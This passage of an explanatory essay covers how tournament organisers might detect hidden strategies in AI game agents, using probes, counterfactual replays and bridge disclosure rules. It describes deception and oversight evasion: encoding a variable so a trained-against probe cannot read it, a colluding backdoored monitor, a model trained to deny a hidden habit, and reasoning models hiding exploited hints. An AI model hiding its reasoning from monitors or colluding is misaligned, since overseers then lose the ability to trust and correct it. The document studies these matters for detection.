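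AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. McGrath and colleagues probed it for human chess concepts, such as king safety or the chance to capture a queen. Many were easy to predict from the network's activations. After enough training, a probe on the tenth layer predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position, with an *R*² above 0.75 (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average). They acknowledge that their probing could establish only correlation, so it did not show which concepts AlphaZero used to choose its moves.

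In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested both whether Leela Chess Zero contains information about future moves and whether it uses that information. They ran the network, a descendant of AlphaZero, without its usual search program on about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve and a weaker version could not. Leela computes a separate set of activations for each square of the board, so the researchers could alter the activations for one square at a time.

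For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position that spoiled the solution. They ran the network on both positions and copied one square's activations from the spoiled run into the original one. The square where the player's *next* move would land, after the opponent's reply, mattered unusually often. Copying that square in the tenth layer reduced the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to cutting its probability from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, leaving out the altered square and the one where the first move lands, the most influential gave a reduction of 0.55.

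A probe could also predict this future move 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained copy. Because the right continuation in a hard puzzle is difficult to find, the probe is unlikely to have worked it out itself. But Jenner and colleagues selected complex puzzles that Leela solved, and examined only one line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extends this work and reports that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, though this varies greatly from position to position.

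A computation can be present and active without deciding the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's final move-choosing step to its earlier layers to see which move the network would have played if it had stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the right move but the final output did not. The tests for look-ahead gave broadly the same results on these puzzles as on solved ones, with somewhat smaller effects. In the last layers, however, the network shifted towards safer moves. When the researchers pushed its activity against this shift, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

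A blackjack network might keep a card count that makes a large bet more likely, while some other tendency holds its usual bet at the minimum. The rule on dependence covers any change in the action probabilities, so the investigator should measure those probabilities after an intervention, not just the bet the agent makes.

The closest of these networks to a learned blackjack agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get them permanently stuck. The agent has a recurrent memory and learned from reward, with no built-in planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that it nevertheless forms internal plans. The researchers used probes to find concepts relevant to planning, tracked how the plans developed, and changed the agent's behavior by altering them. The plans appeared in training around when the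 agent began to benefit from extra computation. The planning resembled a search that works forwards and backwards at once.

The Sokoban result is a good reason to expect that the five steps can work on a recurrent agent. But the developers of the Sokoban, Othello and chess networks were not trying to hide the computation.

### What a probe can miss

The investigator has to decide what to look for. Singh and colleagues' rules, for example, could use only the game features that the researchers had supplied. In blackjack, a probe for the Hi-Lo count would still do well on an agent that used van der Genugten's more exact weights, because Hi-Lo tracks them closely. But it would find nothing in an agent that had learned to predict the order in which a faulty machine returns the cards.

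Some methods search for concepts without naming them first. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's activity for directions linked to its plans. They kept those that contained something absent from human games and that another network could learn to use. Four leading grandmasters then studied example positions and became better at finding AlphaZero's moves. Networks can therefore contain useful concepts that people have no name for, but here it took some of the world's best players to understand them.

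A blackjack investigator has an easier starting point, because she cares only about what changes the bets. She can find the direction in the hidden state that raises the bet most, then check which cards move the state along it. If low cards move the state toward higher bets and tens move it toward lower ones, the agent is counting cards, whatever weights it uses.

Training against a probe makes the search harder. Suppose the organisers penalise the agent in the four-card game whenever a linear probe can read the first card's colour from its memory. Let *s* be +1 for black and −1 for red. The agent could set *u* to +1 or −1 at random and store *u* and *u* × *s*. Neither number alone reveals the colour, and a linear regression on both finds no relationship. But multiplying them gives *u* × *u* × *s* = *s*, so the agent can recover the colour and bet as before.

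This code has the same form as the one that kept a linear probe from reading black and white in Othello-GPT, where nobody had trained the network to evade anything. A two-layer probe could read this code, but training against that probe might produce a more complicated code. A failed probe rules out only the forms of storage that it can read, and the same limit applies when an adversary trains a hidden state to omit a variable.

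The organisers should therefore keep their inspection probes out of training, and try new, more flexible ones afterwards. They should also repeat the counterfactual replays, because an agent that stores the colour in any form will still bet differently after black and red if the stack no longer reveals which card came first.

### The case for looking inside

The strongest recent case for inspection concerns lying in language models. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's Deception Team, 2026) compares *black-box* monitoring, which reads only a model's inputs and outputs, with *white-box* methods, which use its internal activity. The team argues that a model needs an internal representation of the truth to lie consistently across many situations, and that a probe can learn to read that representation.

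FAR.AI built several models to show how black-box monitoring can fail. One acted as a safety monitor and judged nearly all transcripts accurately, but it approved its own answers when they helped with biological weapons. A linear probe has no goals, so it cannot collude like this. Another model always used the word "incidentally" in answers about physics and denied doing so unless the questioner gave a password. This shows that questioning a model is unreliable, but it is weaker evidence against relying on outputs alone, because anyone who compared the physics answers could notice the word.

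The team acknowledges that probes can lose information, pick out the wrong feature, or fail in situations unlike those in their training. These problems can be serious. In the Othello and Leela results, a reasonable probe got about a quarter of the squares wrong because it described the discs by colour, rules explained fewer than half of the neurons in a layer, and a correct internal solution did not always determine the move. An inspector who relied on a probe alone could therefore clear an agent that broke the rule or accuse one that obeyed it.

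FAR.AI also expects models to evade probes less readily than output monitors in ordinary reinforcement learning, because a model's abilities depend on its existing representations and training puts less direct pressure on internal activity than on outputs. Its own experiments found surprisingly little evasion, though it notes that some earlier work suggests the opposite. Even if FAR.AI is right, this would not protect an organiser from a developer who deliberately trains an agent to defeat inspection.

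Card counting is in one respect easier to look for inside a network than deception is. Smith and colleagues doubted that researchers could label examples of deception with confidence, but a simulator can give the exact count before every bet. The investigator can therefore tell when her probe is wrong and clearly predict the effect of an intervention on the count.

The inspector should still test her methods on agents whose workings she knows. *Hidden Cognition Detection Methods and Benchmarks* proposes training two groups of models that appear to do the same task, with only one group performing a hidden computation, and then checking whether a method can tell the groups apart. A tournament organiser could train a mixture of rememberers and stack readers and ask the inspector to sort them without labels. The organiser could then use her error rates to judge how far to trust her verdict on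 an entrant, provided the entrant's network is similar to the ones she practised on.

### What access an inspector needs

Each kind of test requires more access than a game record provides.

| Purpose | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Replay altered histories | A copy of the agent that the inspector can run and reset |
| Train a probe | The network's internal activity at each decision |
| Compare the probe with an untrained network | The network's design, so that she can build a copy with random weights |
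| Change the internal count | The ability to overwrite activity while the network is running |
| Find out whether the developer trained against a probe | The training program and its records |

The weights and the software that runs them are enough for the first four. The inspector also has to confirm that they belong to the agent that plays in the tournament. The simplest way is for the organisers to run every entrant on their own computers and keep the files they ran.

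Inspecting a network of the size that most game agents use takes a modest amount of computing. Leela's network has 109 million weights, and Jenner and colleagues ran all their experiments in about a day on one fast graphics processor. The inspector's time is likely to be the larger expense, because she has to choose the variables, build the controls and interpret the results for each new design.

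Developers may refuse to hand over weights that a rival could copy. The organisers could instead inspect the agent on the developer's premises, or send test software for the developer to run under supervision. Both arrangements protect the weights, but the inspector has to verify that the developer has not substituted a different network.

Commercial language models are the hardest to inspect. A customer usually receives only the model's text, and many providers hide or summarise its reasoning, so the organisers cannot train a probe on the model's internal activity or change that activity. The provider would have to run these tests, and the organisers would have to rely on its report.

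## Requiring the agent to disclose its methods

Organisers who cannot inspect a network can require its developer, or the agent itself, to explain how it plays. Contract bridge already requires this of human partners, because a pair's bids work as a code and the game would be unfair if only that pair could read it.

### What a bid tells the other players

Each of the four players sees only their own 13 cards. In the auction, the two pairs compete to name a target for the play. A bid of 4♠, for example, is an offer to win ten of the 13 tricks (four more than six) with spades as trumps, the suit that beats the others. Every bid must be higher than the last, and the auction ends after three passes in a row. The last bid becomes the contract, and the pair that made it gains points if they win enough tricks and loses points otherwise.

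High contracts earn large bonuses, so partners use the low bids to find out what they hold between them. They measure strength in high-card points: 4 for an ace, 3 for a king, 2 for a queen and 1 for a jack. In Standard American Yellow Card, a simple system popular in online play, an opening bid of 1♥ shows at least five hearts and 12 points. An opening bid of 2♣ shows at least 22 points, whatever the player holds in clubs. Some partnerships have hundreds of pages of notes on such agreements, according to *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding* (Lockhart, Burch and colleagues, 2020).

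### The duty in Law 40

Bridge's Law 40, *Partnership Understandings*, requires each pair to make its understandings available to its opponents, whether the partners discussed them or acquired them by playing together. When an opponent asks about a bid, the bidder's partner must disclose all the special information he has "through partnership agreement or partnership experience". He need not disclose inferences from what bridge players generally know.

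Suppose South knows that North sometimes opens 1♥ with only four hearts. South must tell an opponent who asks, because he learned it from playing with North. He need not add that a player with many hearts probably has fewer spades, since any bridge player can work that out.

A player may depart from his announced system, for example by bluffing, if his partner has no more reason than the opponents to expect it. If he does so repeatedly, his partner will come to expect it, and the departure becomes an understanding that the pair must disclose. The director, who referees the tournament, adjusts the score if an opponent lacked information that was crucial to his choice and was harmed as a result. Organisers may also ban understandings that many entrants would not readily follow.

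Law 40 requires a player to disclose what his partner can learn from a bid, but not how the bidder chose it. This makes the duty easier to apply to a network, because organisers can measure what its bids reveal without interpreting its weights.

### Why self-play strains the rule

An agent trained by playing with copies of itself shares every weight and every training deal with its partner, so each has learned to use almost any regularity in the other's bidding. The law covers this knowledge, because it treats understandings gained through experience the same as those reached by discussion. But nobody has put the knowledge into words, and even the developer may not know it. The exemption for general knowledge is little help to an agent trained without human games, because such an agent has learned nothing from other bridge players.

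In *Automatic Bridge Bidding Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yeh and Lin (2016) trained such an agent from raw cards, then listed the meanings of its opening bids beside those in Standard American. In the table, "balanced" means the cards are spread fairly evenly across the suits, and 1NT is a bid to play without trumps.

| Opening bid | Standard American | Yeh and Lin's agent |
|---|---|---|
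| 1♦ | 12+ points, 3+ diamonds | 10+ points, 5+ hearts |
| 1♥ | 12+ points, 5+ hearts | 12+ points, 5+ spades |
| 1♠ | 12+ points, 5+ spades | 16+ points, balanced |
| 1NT | 15–17 points, balanced | 12+ points, 6+ diamonds |

An opponent who assumed the standard meanings would misread all four bids. In this experiment the opponents always passed, so the bids misled nobody. On average, the agent's contracts fell short of the best available by 2.70 IMPs (International Match Points, the scale used to compare scores in team matches). Those of WBridge5, a program that has won the computer world championship several times, fell short by 3.00.

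Yeh and Lin also trained a version that estimated its partner's points and the number of cards its partner held in each suit. In one deal, after two bids from a partner with five spades and 5 points, it estimated 5.1 spades and 5.0 points. In another, it estimated three diamonds for a partner who held five. Adding these estimates did not make the agent bid worse. The estimates are close to what an opponent would ask for under Law 40, so a developer could build an agent that produces its own disclosures.

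### How learned bidders have been tested

Later researchers let the opponents bid too, which made disclosure matter. Rong, Qin and An (2019), in *Competitive Bridge Bidding with Deep Neural Networks*, trained one network to estimate the partner's cards and another to choose the bid. Both learned first from about a million expert games and then from self-play. Over 10,000 deals, the pair of networks beat a version without the estimates by 1.09 IMPs per deal, a large gain from reading a partner's bids well. Rong and colleagues describe no step that gave WBridge5, the opposing program, the same information about the bids it faced. They did not translate the system into a convention for playing with humans, leaving that to future work.

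| Learned bidder | Average gain over WBridge5, IMPs per deal | Deals | What the opponents learned about its bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rong and colleagues (2019) | +0.25 | 64 | No disclosure described |
| Lockhart and colleagues (2020) | +0.85 | 10,000 | Disclosure rules set aside, but the agent started from a known system |
| Kita and colleagues (2024) | +1.24 | 1,000 | No disclosure described |

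The 2019 result comes from 64 deals, too few to show much. Lockhart and colleagues' standard error of 0.05 IMPs over 10,000 deals implies a standard deviation of about 5 IMPs per deal. Over 64 deals, that would give a standard error of about 0.6 IMPs, more than twice the reported gain.

Lockhart and colleagues followed earlier work in ignoring the disclosure requirement, but warned that agents trained without human games may gain points by "confusing" WBridge5 with unexpected conventions, which would be illegal in real bridge. The warning applies most clearly to a 2019 system by Gong and colleagues, which learned from self-play alone and reportedly beat WBridge5 by 0.41 IMPs per deal. It applies less to Rong and colleagues' system, which started from expert games.

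Lockhart and colleagues first trained their agents to imitate WBridge5, using a public set of a million deals in which it played Standard American. One agent then practised with the imitation of WBridge5 as its partner, which kept it close to the known system. The other practised with a copy of itself. With extra search before each bid, the first agent beat WBridge5 by 0.56 IMPs per deal and the second by 0.85. Staying compatible therefore reduced the winning margin by about 0.3 IMPs per deal, although some of the difference may come from bids that WBridge5 misinterpreted.

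They also looked at deals in which one pair never bid, whichever program held the cards. The best agent still gained 0.37 IMPs per deal on these, so it did not win only by confusing its opponents' bidding. But these deals make up about a fifth of the total, and the agent may have gained from confusion on the rest.

Like Rong and colleagues, they scored each deal without playing the cards, using a calculation that assumes everyone can see all four hands. In real bridge, defenders use the auction to decide which cards to play, and a pair that conceals the meaning of its bids makes this harder. The scoring can't measure that advantage because it gives the defenders perfect information anyway.

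Kita, Koyamada and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI*, trained their agent first on the same public deals, then by self-play against earlier versions of itself. They tested it against WBridge5, which used its own bidding system rather than the one in those deals. The gain of 1.24 IMPs is large and, with a standard error of 0.19, very unlikely to be luck. But they don't report explaining the agent's bids to WBridge5, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain with disclosure.

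An unfamiliar bidding system does not guarantee a win. Despite many attempts, Kita and colleagues could not beat WBridge5 without first training on recorded deals, which casts doubt on Gong and colleagues' result. In one of the five runs reported in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), the evolved bidding rules rewarded suit bids without any upper limit. Auctions climbed to contracts for all 13 tricks, which then failed, and the program lost to WBridge5 by more than 5,000 points per deal.

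A fairer test would be to play each deal twice, once with the opponents receiving explanations and once without. The difference in score would measure what the agent gains from concealment. The opponents must be able to use the explanations, so a network that accepts an estimate of each hidden hand would be a better choice than WBridge5.

### Disclosure between programs

The World Computer-Bridge Championship had to apply the duty to programs long before these networks existed. The American Contract Bridge League (ACBL) published detailed conditions for the 2004 event in *World Computer-Bridge Championship, VIII*, and the championship's website describes its conditions as applying "as of 2004 and forward".

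Each team consisted of four identical programs, so a single convention card, a form listing the program's agreements, described them all. In 2005, developers had to submit the card a month early so that their rivals could program defences (Levy, 2005, *The 9th Annual World Computer-Bridge Championship*).

During play, a program or its operator explained uncommon bids to the opponents using a fixed list of phrases, such as "at least [n] cards in [suit]", "[n1] to [n2] total points" or "Forcing for one round", which means that the bidder's partner must not pass yet. The opponents' operators could enter this information by hand. If a program received wrong information, the organisers preferred to replay the deal with the correct explanation, and they did not penalise honest mistakes. Every entrant had to submit a copy of its program, and the organisers could test each program before, during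 and after the event.

The organisers reduced the need for explanations by restricting the bidding systems. ACBL's *Allowable Systems and Conventions* excluded systems that would require extensive programming by opponents, and it also excluded artificial opening bids at the one level. Yeh and Lin's agent would have broken the second rule with its 1♥ opening, which shows spades.

These conditions suited programs whose developers had written most of the bidding rules themselves and could copy them onto the card. The developer of a self-trained network would have to work out its rules from its behaviour. Levy expected "partner understanding" to become one of the great advantages of bridge programs, but it is also the hardest thing to write on a card.

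Replaying deals makes one part of Law 40 easier to apply to programs. A human director has to judge whether an opponent would have chosen differently with the missing information. With programs, the organisers can restore the position, supply the information and see what the opponent does.

### Finding out what a bid means

The developer or the organisers can work out the meaning of a bid by sampling.

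1. Fix the auction so far and the scoring conditions.
2. Deal a large number of random 13-card hands.
3. Give each hand to the agent and record the probability that it would make the bid. If the player has already made other calls in the auction, multiply by the probability of each of those calls with the same hand.
4. Keep each hand with the resulting probability.
5. Report how often the hands that remain contain each number of points and each suit length.

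In symbols, the probability of keeping a hand *x* is

π(*a*₁ | *h*₁, *x*) × π(*a*₂ | *h*₂, *x*) × … × π(*a*ₖ | *h*ₖ, *x*),

where *a*₁ to *a*ₖ are the player's calls, including passes, and each *h* is the auction just before that call. The hands that remain follow the distribution that a partner should infer from the calls alone, because every hand was equally likely before the auction.

Suppose an agent opens 1♥ on every hand with at least 12 points and five spades, and on no others. About 6% of random hands qualify, so a sample of 100,000 hands would include roughly 6,100 of them.

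| Feature of the hand | Share of the hands that remain |
|---|---|
| 12–14 points | 59% |
| 15–17 points | 29% |
| 18 or more points | 12% |
| Five spades | 71% |
| Six or more spades | 29% |

With this many hands, the sampling error in each percentage is less than one percentage point. The table shows that the hand is usually near the minimum, which an opponent doesn't learn from the correct but less informative explanation "12 or more points, five or more spades".

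Frequencies are especially useful for disclosing bluffs. Suppose the agent also opens 1♥ with some very weak hands, which make up 2% of its 1♥ openings. A card that gives the range as 12 or more points is then wrong, and widening the range to 0 or more makes it almost useless. The agent's partner has trained with these bluffs, so it has more reason than the opponents to expect them. Law 40 would therefore require the pair to disclose them, which a table that includes the 2% does exactly.

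Sampling becomes harder later in the auction. If only one hand in 100,000 fits a sequence of calls, a million random hands will include about ten that fit. The organisers can deal more hands, or deal plausible hands more often and correct for this when they calculate the percentages.

When they search, Lockhart and colleagues' agents already deal random cards to the other three players, keep the deals that fit the bids so far, and estimate how the auction would continue. They consider up to 100,000 deals for each decision. A tournament could require an agent that does this to give its opponents an equivalent sample of its own possible hands.

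But the agent filters these deals using its network alone, because running a full search for every imagined bid would take too much computing. Its actual bids also depend on the search, so a summary based on the network would describe a slightly different player from the one that competes. The difference is large enough to matter, since search raised the self-partnered agent's gain from 0.57 to 0.85 IMPs per deal. The organisers could allow extra time before the tournament to sample the complete agent, at least for common auctions, or ban search during bidding.

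### What the summary leaves out

Separate tables for each suit can hide how the suit lengths are related. Suppose a bid shows either six hearts and two spades or six spades and two hearts, with equal probability. Each table would show two cards half the time and six cards half the time. An opponent might conclude that there is a one in four chance of six cards in both suits, although this never happens. Giving the opponent a sample of complete hands avoids this mistake. She can also discard every hand containing a card that she holds.

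Summaries of points and suit lengths also leave out agreements about particular cards. Suppose an agent chooses between two otherwise equivalent bids according to whether it holds the ace of clubs. Its partner may use this information, but the summaries for the two bids could look almost the same. Complete hands contain the pattern, but the opponent still has to find it, which a program might do by training its own network on a large sample of hands.

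A program can learn much about how another program bids from records of its deals. Lockhart and colleagues trained a network on WBridge5's recorded deals, and it predicted 93.9% of WBridge5's calls in new deals. This figure somewhat overstates what the network learned, because many calls are easy to predict. Over half of the calls in Rong and colleagues' expert data, for example, were passes. Even so, publishing a million self-play deals may disclose an agent's methods to a program better than any convention card would.

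The summary also leaves out what happens after the bid. Opponents may want to know whether the bidder's partner is allowed to pass, which the championship's system covers with phrases such as "Forcing for one round" and "Promises a rebid". The organisers can check this by sampling the partner's hands and counting how often it passes.

In another respect, sampling reveals more than Law 40 requires, because it includes inferences any bridge player could make. The organisers could compare the agent's distribution with that of a published system and require explanations only where the two differ substantially. An agent that began with Standard American would have much less to disclose than one like Yeh and Lin's.

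### Checking the disclosure

An opponent can compare the summary with the agent's cards once a deal is over. If the agent claims that 1♥ always shows five spades, a single exception disproves it. Claims about frequency take longer to check. Suppose the summary gives a bluffing rate of 2% for 1♥ openings, but the true rate is 10%. An honest agent would bluff five or more times in about one of every 300 series of 50 openings, while the dishonest agent would do so in 57% of them. A rule that flags five or more bluffs in 50 openings would therefore make few false accusations but miss many violators.

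Fifty such openings would take more than 800 chances to open the bidding, while a preliminary match in the 2004 championship had only 20 deals. The organisers can check much faster by using the copy that each entrant submits to repeat the sampling with new random hands, then comparing the results with the card. Because the 2004 conditions also allowed developers to improve their programs between matches, the organisers would have to repeat this check after every change that might affect the bidding.

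This check covers only the features chosen for measurement. A pair could disclose its suit lengths truthfully and still use a secret code for something else. The convention gap and Boonstra and Meester's method for finding hidden signals could help detect such a code, because unexplained success would suggest that the disclosure is incomplete.

### NooK and explainable play

A different approach is to build the agent so that people can follow its decisions. *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players* (Brogan) describes a test in Paris in March 2022, in which the French company NukkAI compared a bridge program called NooK with eight world champions. The champions played 800 deals in 80 sets of ten, controlling their own cards and their partner's against two robot opponents. NooK then played against the same robots and outperformed the champions by a substantial margin.

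NooK uses probabilistic logic programming, which combines explicit logical rules with probabilities. Stephen Muggleton of Imperial College London, whose group developed the underlying approach, argued that such "white box" systems can explain their decisions to people, which ordinary neural networks cannot easily do. This matters in bridge because the rules require players to explain their bids.

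The contest did not test that ability. It had no bidding, and NooK controlled both hands on its side, so NooK had no partner to exchange information with and nothing to disclose to its opponents. *Artificial intelligence keeps beating humans at games* (Vanian, 2022) reports that the AI researcher Noam Brown made similar objections to calling the result a victory over human champions. He called bidding "the hardest part" and pointed out that playing with adaptable humans is much harder than playing with a fixed program.

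NooK was also not entirely a white box. According to *Bridge to Explainable AI*, ordinary neural networks trained to copy a solver that could see everyone's cards chose NooK's cards for the first few tricks. After that, NooK estimated the probability that each card would win the current trick and used random sampling to estimate how many tricks would follow. A person could understand those two estimates as reasons for playing a card, but they don't explain the networks' earlier choices.

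Brogan reports that the researchers planned to apply the approach to bidding next. Bidding would test explanation better, because opponents would rely on the explanations during the game and the organisers could check them against the agent's cards afterwards.

### Asking a language model for its reasons

Anyone can ask a language-model agent to disclose why it made a bid, but its answer is another output of the model and need not describe the computation that produced the bid.

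In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with multiple-choice questions. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If the model switched to the suggested answer after the hint was added, they inferred that it had used the hint and checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

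The researchers then trained models on tasks with a hint that pointed to a wrong but rewarded answer. The models learned to exploit the hint almost every time, but in most of these tasks they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases, even though nobody had penalised them for mentioning it. This is the more worrying result for an organiser, because an agent trained to win might also exploit forbidden information and leave it out of its explanation.

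*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's stated method with its internal one. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of its network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one. The mismatch need not have been an attempt to deceive, because the model had learned how people explain addition from human text, separately from learning how to add.

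Stated reasons are more reliable when the model needs to write them down to solve the problem. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) made the hidden behaviour in earlier experiments harder to carry out, so the models had to work through it in their written reasoning, where a monitor could see it. Likewise, a model might have to write down a long calculation about the cards left in a shoe, but it could act on a simple hint, or on a rough impression that many low cards have gone, without mentioning either.

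FAR.AI's 2026 model was trained to deny its habit of using the word "incidentally", so it does not show how often ordinary models make false statements about themselves. The 2025 experiments all used models that are now old, and their rates may not apply to current ones.

An organiser can still use a language model's explanation by testing the prediction it implies with a counterfactual replay. If the explanation for a bid of 1♥ is that the hand has five spades, the organiser can replace a spade with a diamond and see whether the bid changes. An explanation that fails this test is wrong or incomplete, whether or not it was deliberately misleading.
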